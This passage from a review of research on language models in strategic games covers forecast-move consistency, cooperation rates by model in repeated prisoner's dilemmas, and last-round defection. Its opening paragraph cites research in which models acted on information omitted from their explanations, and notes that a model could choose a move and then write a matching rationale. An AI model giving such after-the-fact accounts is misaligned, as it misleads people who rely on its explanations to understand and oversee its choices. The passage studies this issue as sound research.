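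A model's text about its opponent may also have little to do with how the model chose its move. Zhang and Sarkar cite earlier research in which models acted on information they left out of their explanations. In Zhang and Sarkar's own games, when the prompt described the opponent's level, the models' moves almost always fit their stated forecasts. The forecast is therefore a good guide to the move, but a model could also choose a move first and then write a forecast to match it.

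In some trials with past moves, the models' choices did not match their forecasts. In the game of asking for points, models facing a level-9 opponent usually predicted that it would ask for 52. The best response to 52 is 50, which earns 74, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar treat this as falling back on the level-0 move. However, this opponent asks for 52 only 76% of the time, so asking for 50 would earn 68.3 on average, while asking for 70 always earns 70. Asking for 70 was therefore the better choice on average, whether or not the models had worked this out.

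Cobben and colleagues used another language model to classify 12,255 written explanations from four models. When the two copies reached the best joint outcome, maximising one's own payoff appeared 27 percentage points less often in the explanations, and concern for total welfare appeared 21 percentage points more often. These differences help predict behaviour, but they don't show what caused it.

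Experiments that change the text are more informative. In the concert game, for example, making GPT-4 write a prediction first changed its next move, so the prediction affected its choice.

### The last round

Repeated games with a known end test whether a model looks ahead, but not whether it can keep track of a long project. The games are short, and the prompt usually repeats the whole history before each move, so the model doesn't have to store a plan or decide what to write down.

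The largest of these studies, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), tested 25 models on 38 games. Its prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the running example and usually lasted ten rounds. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models didn't all face the same opponents, and each frontier model played each fixed strategy only once per game. These limitations can't explain the whole difference, since GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated even when its opponent had just cooperated.

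| Model | First round | Last round | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. Affonso compares this with an equilibrium in which players build a reputation and exploit it at the end. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting is also the best plan against a tit-for-tat player, so the pattern shows that Gemini 3 Pro was sensitive to the end of the game, but not which kind of model produced the behavior. GPT-5 Nano always defected, which fits the equilibrium of the ten-round game but would earn only about 14 points against tit-for-tat.

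Opus 4.6 would give up little by cooperating to the end against tit-for-tat, earning 30 points instead of the best possible 32. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, though he can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward reasoning. Its cooperation rate fell from nearly 100% to 57%, but this is not clear evidence that it looked ahead, because some opponents defected whatever it did and Opus usually retaliated.

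In the one-shot scenarios, Gemini 3 Pro rarely reached mutual cooperation, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so almost every time. This supports the contrast between the two families. Gemini's cooperation seems to depend on whether the other player can respond in a later round.

The Gemini 3 models almost never cooperate right after a defection, and Affonso also calls them grudge-holders for this. Tit-for-tat never cooperates then either, so the behavior doesn't show that the models hold grudges.

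These habits don't carry over reliably to new versions. The cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but was 48.4% for the larger GPT-5.4. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

Some smaller models respond to a description of the horizon without using it to plan. In a working draft, Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a ten-round game with four players. Each token that a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. People typically contribute about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds. The Qwen models' contributions stayed level or rose.

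The models contributed more when the prompt described an indefinite game than when it specified a fixed number of rounds. Yet they didn't contribute less when Teo marked the last round. He concludes that the models associate indefinite games with cooperation and don't reason backwards from the end. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the tenth round suggests that this isn't true of all language models.
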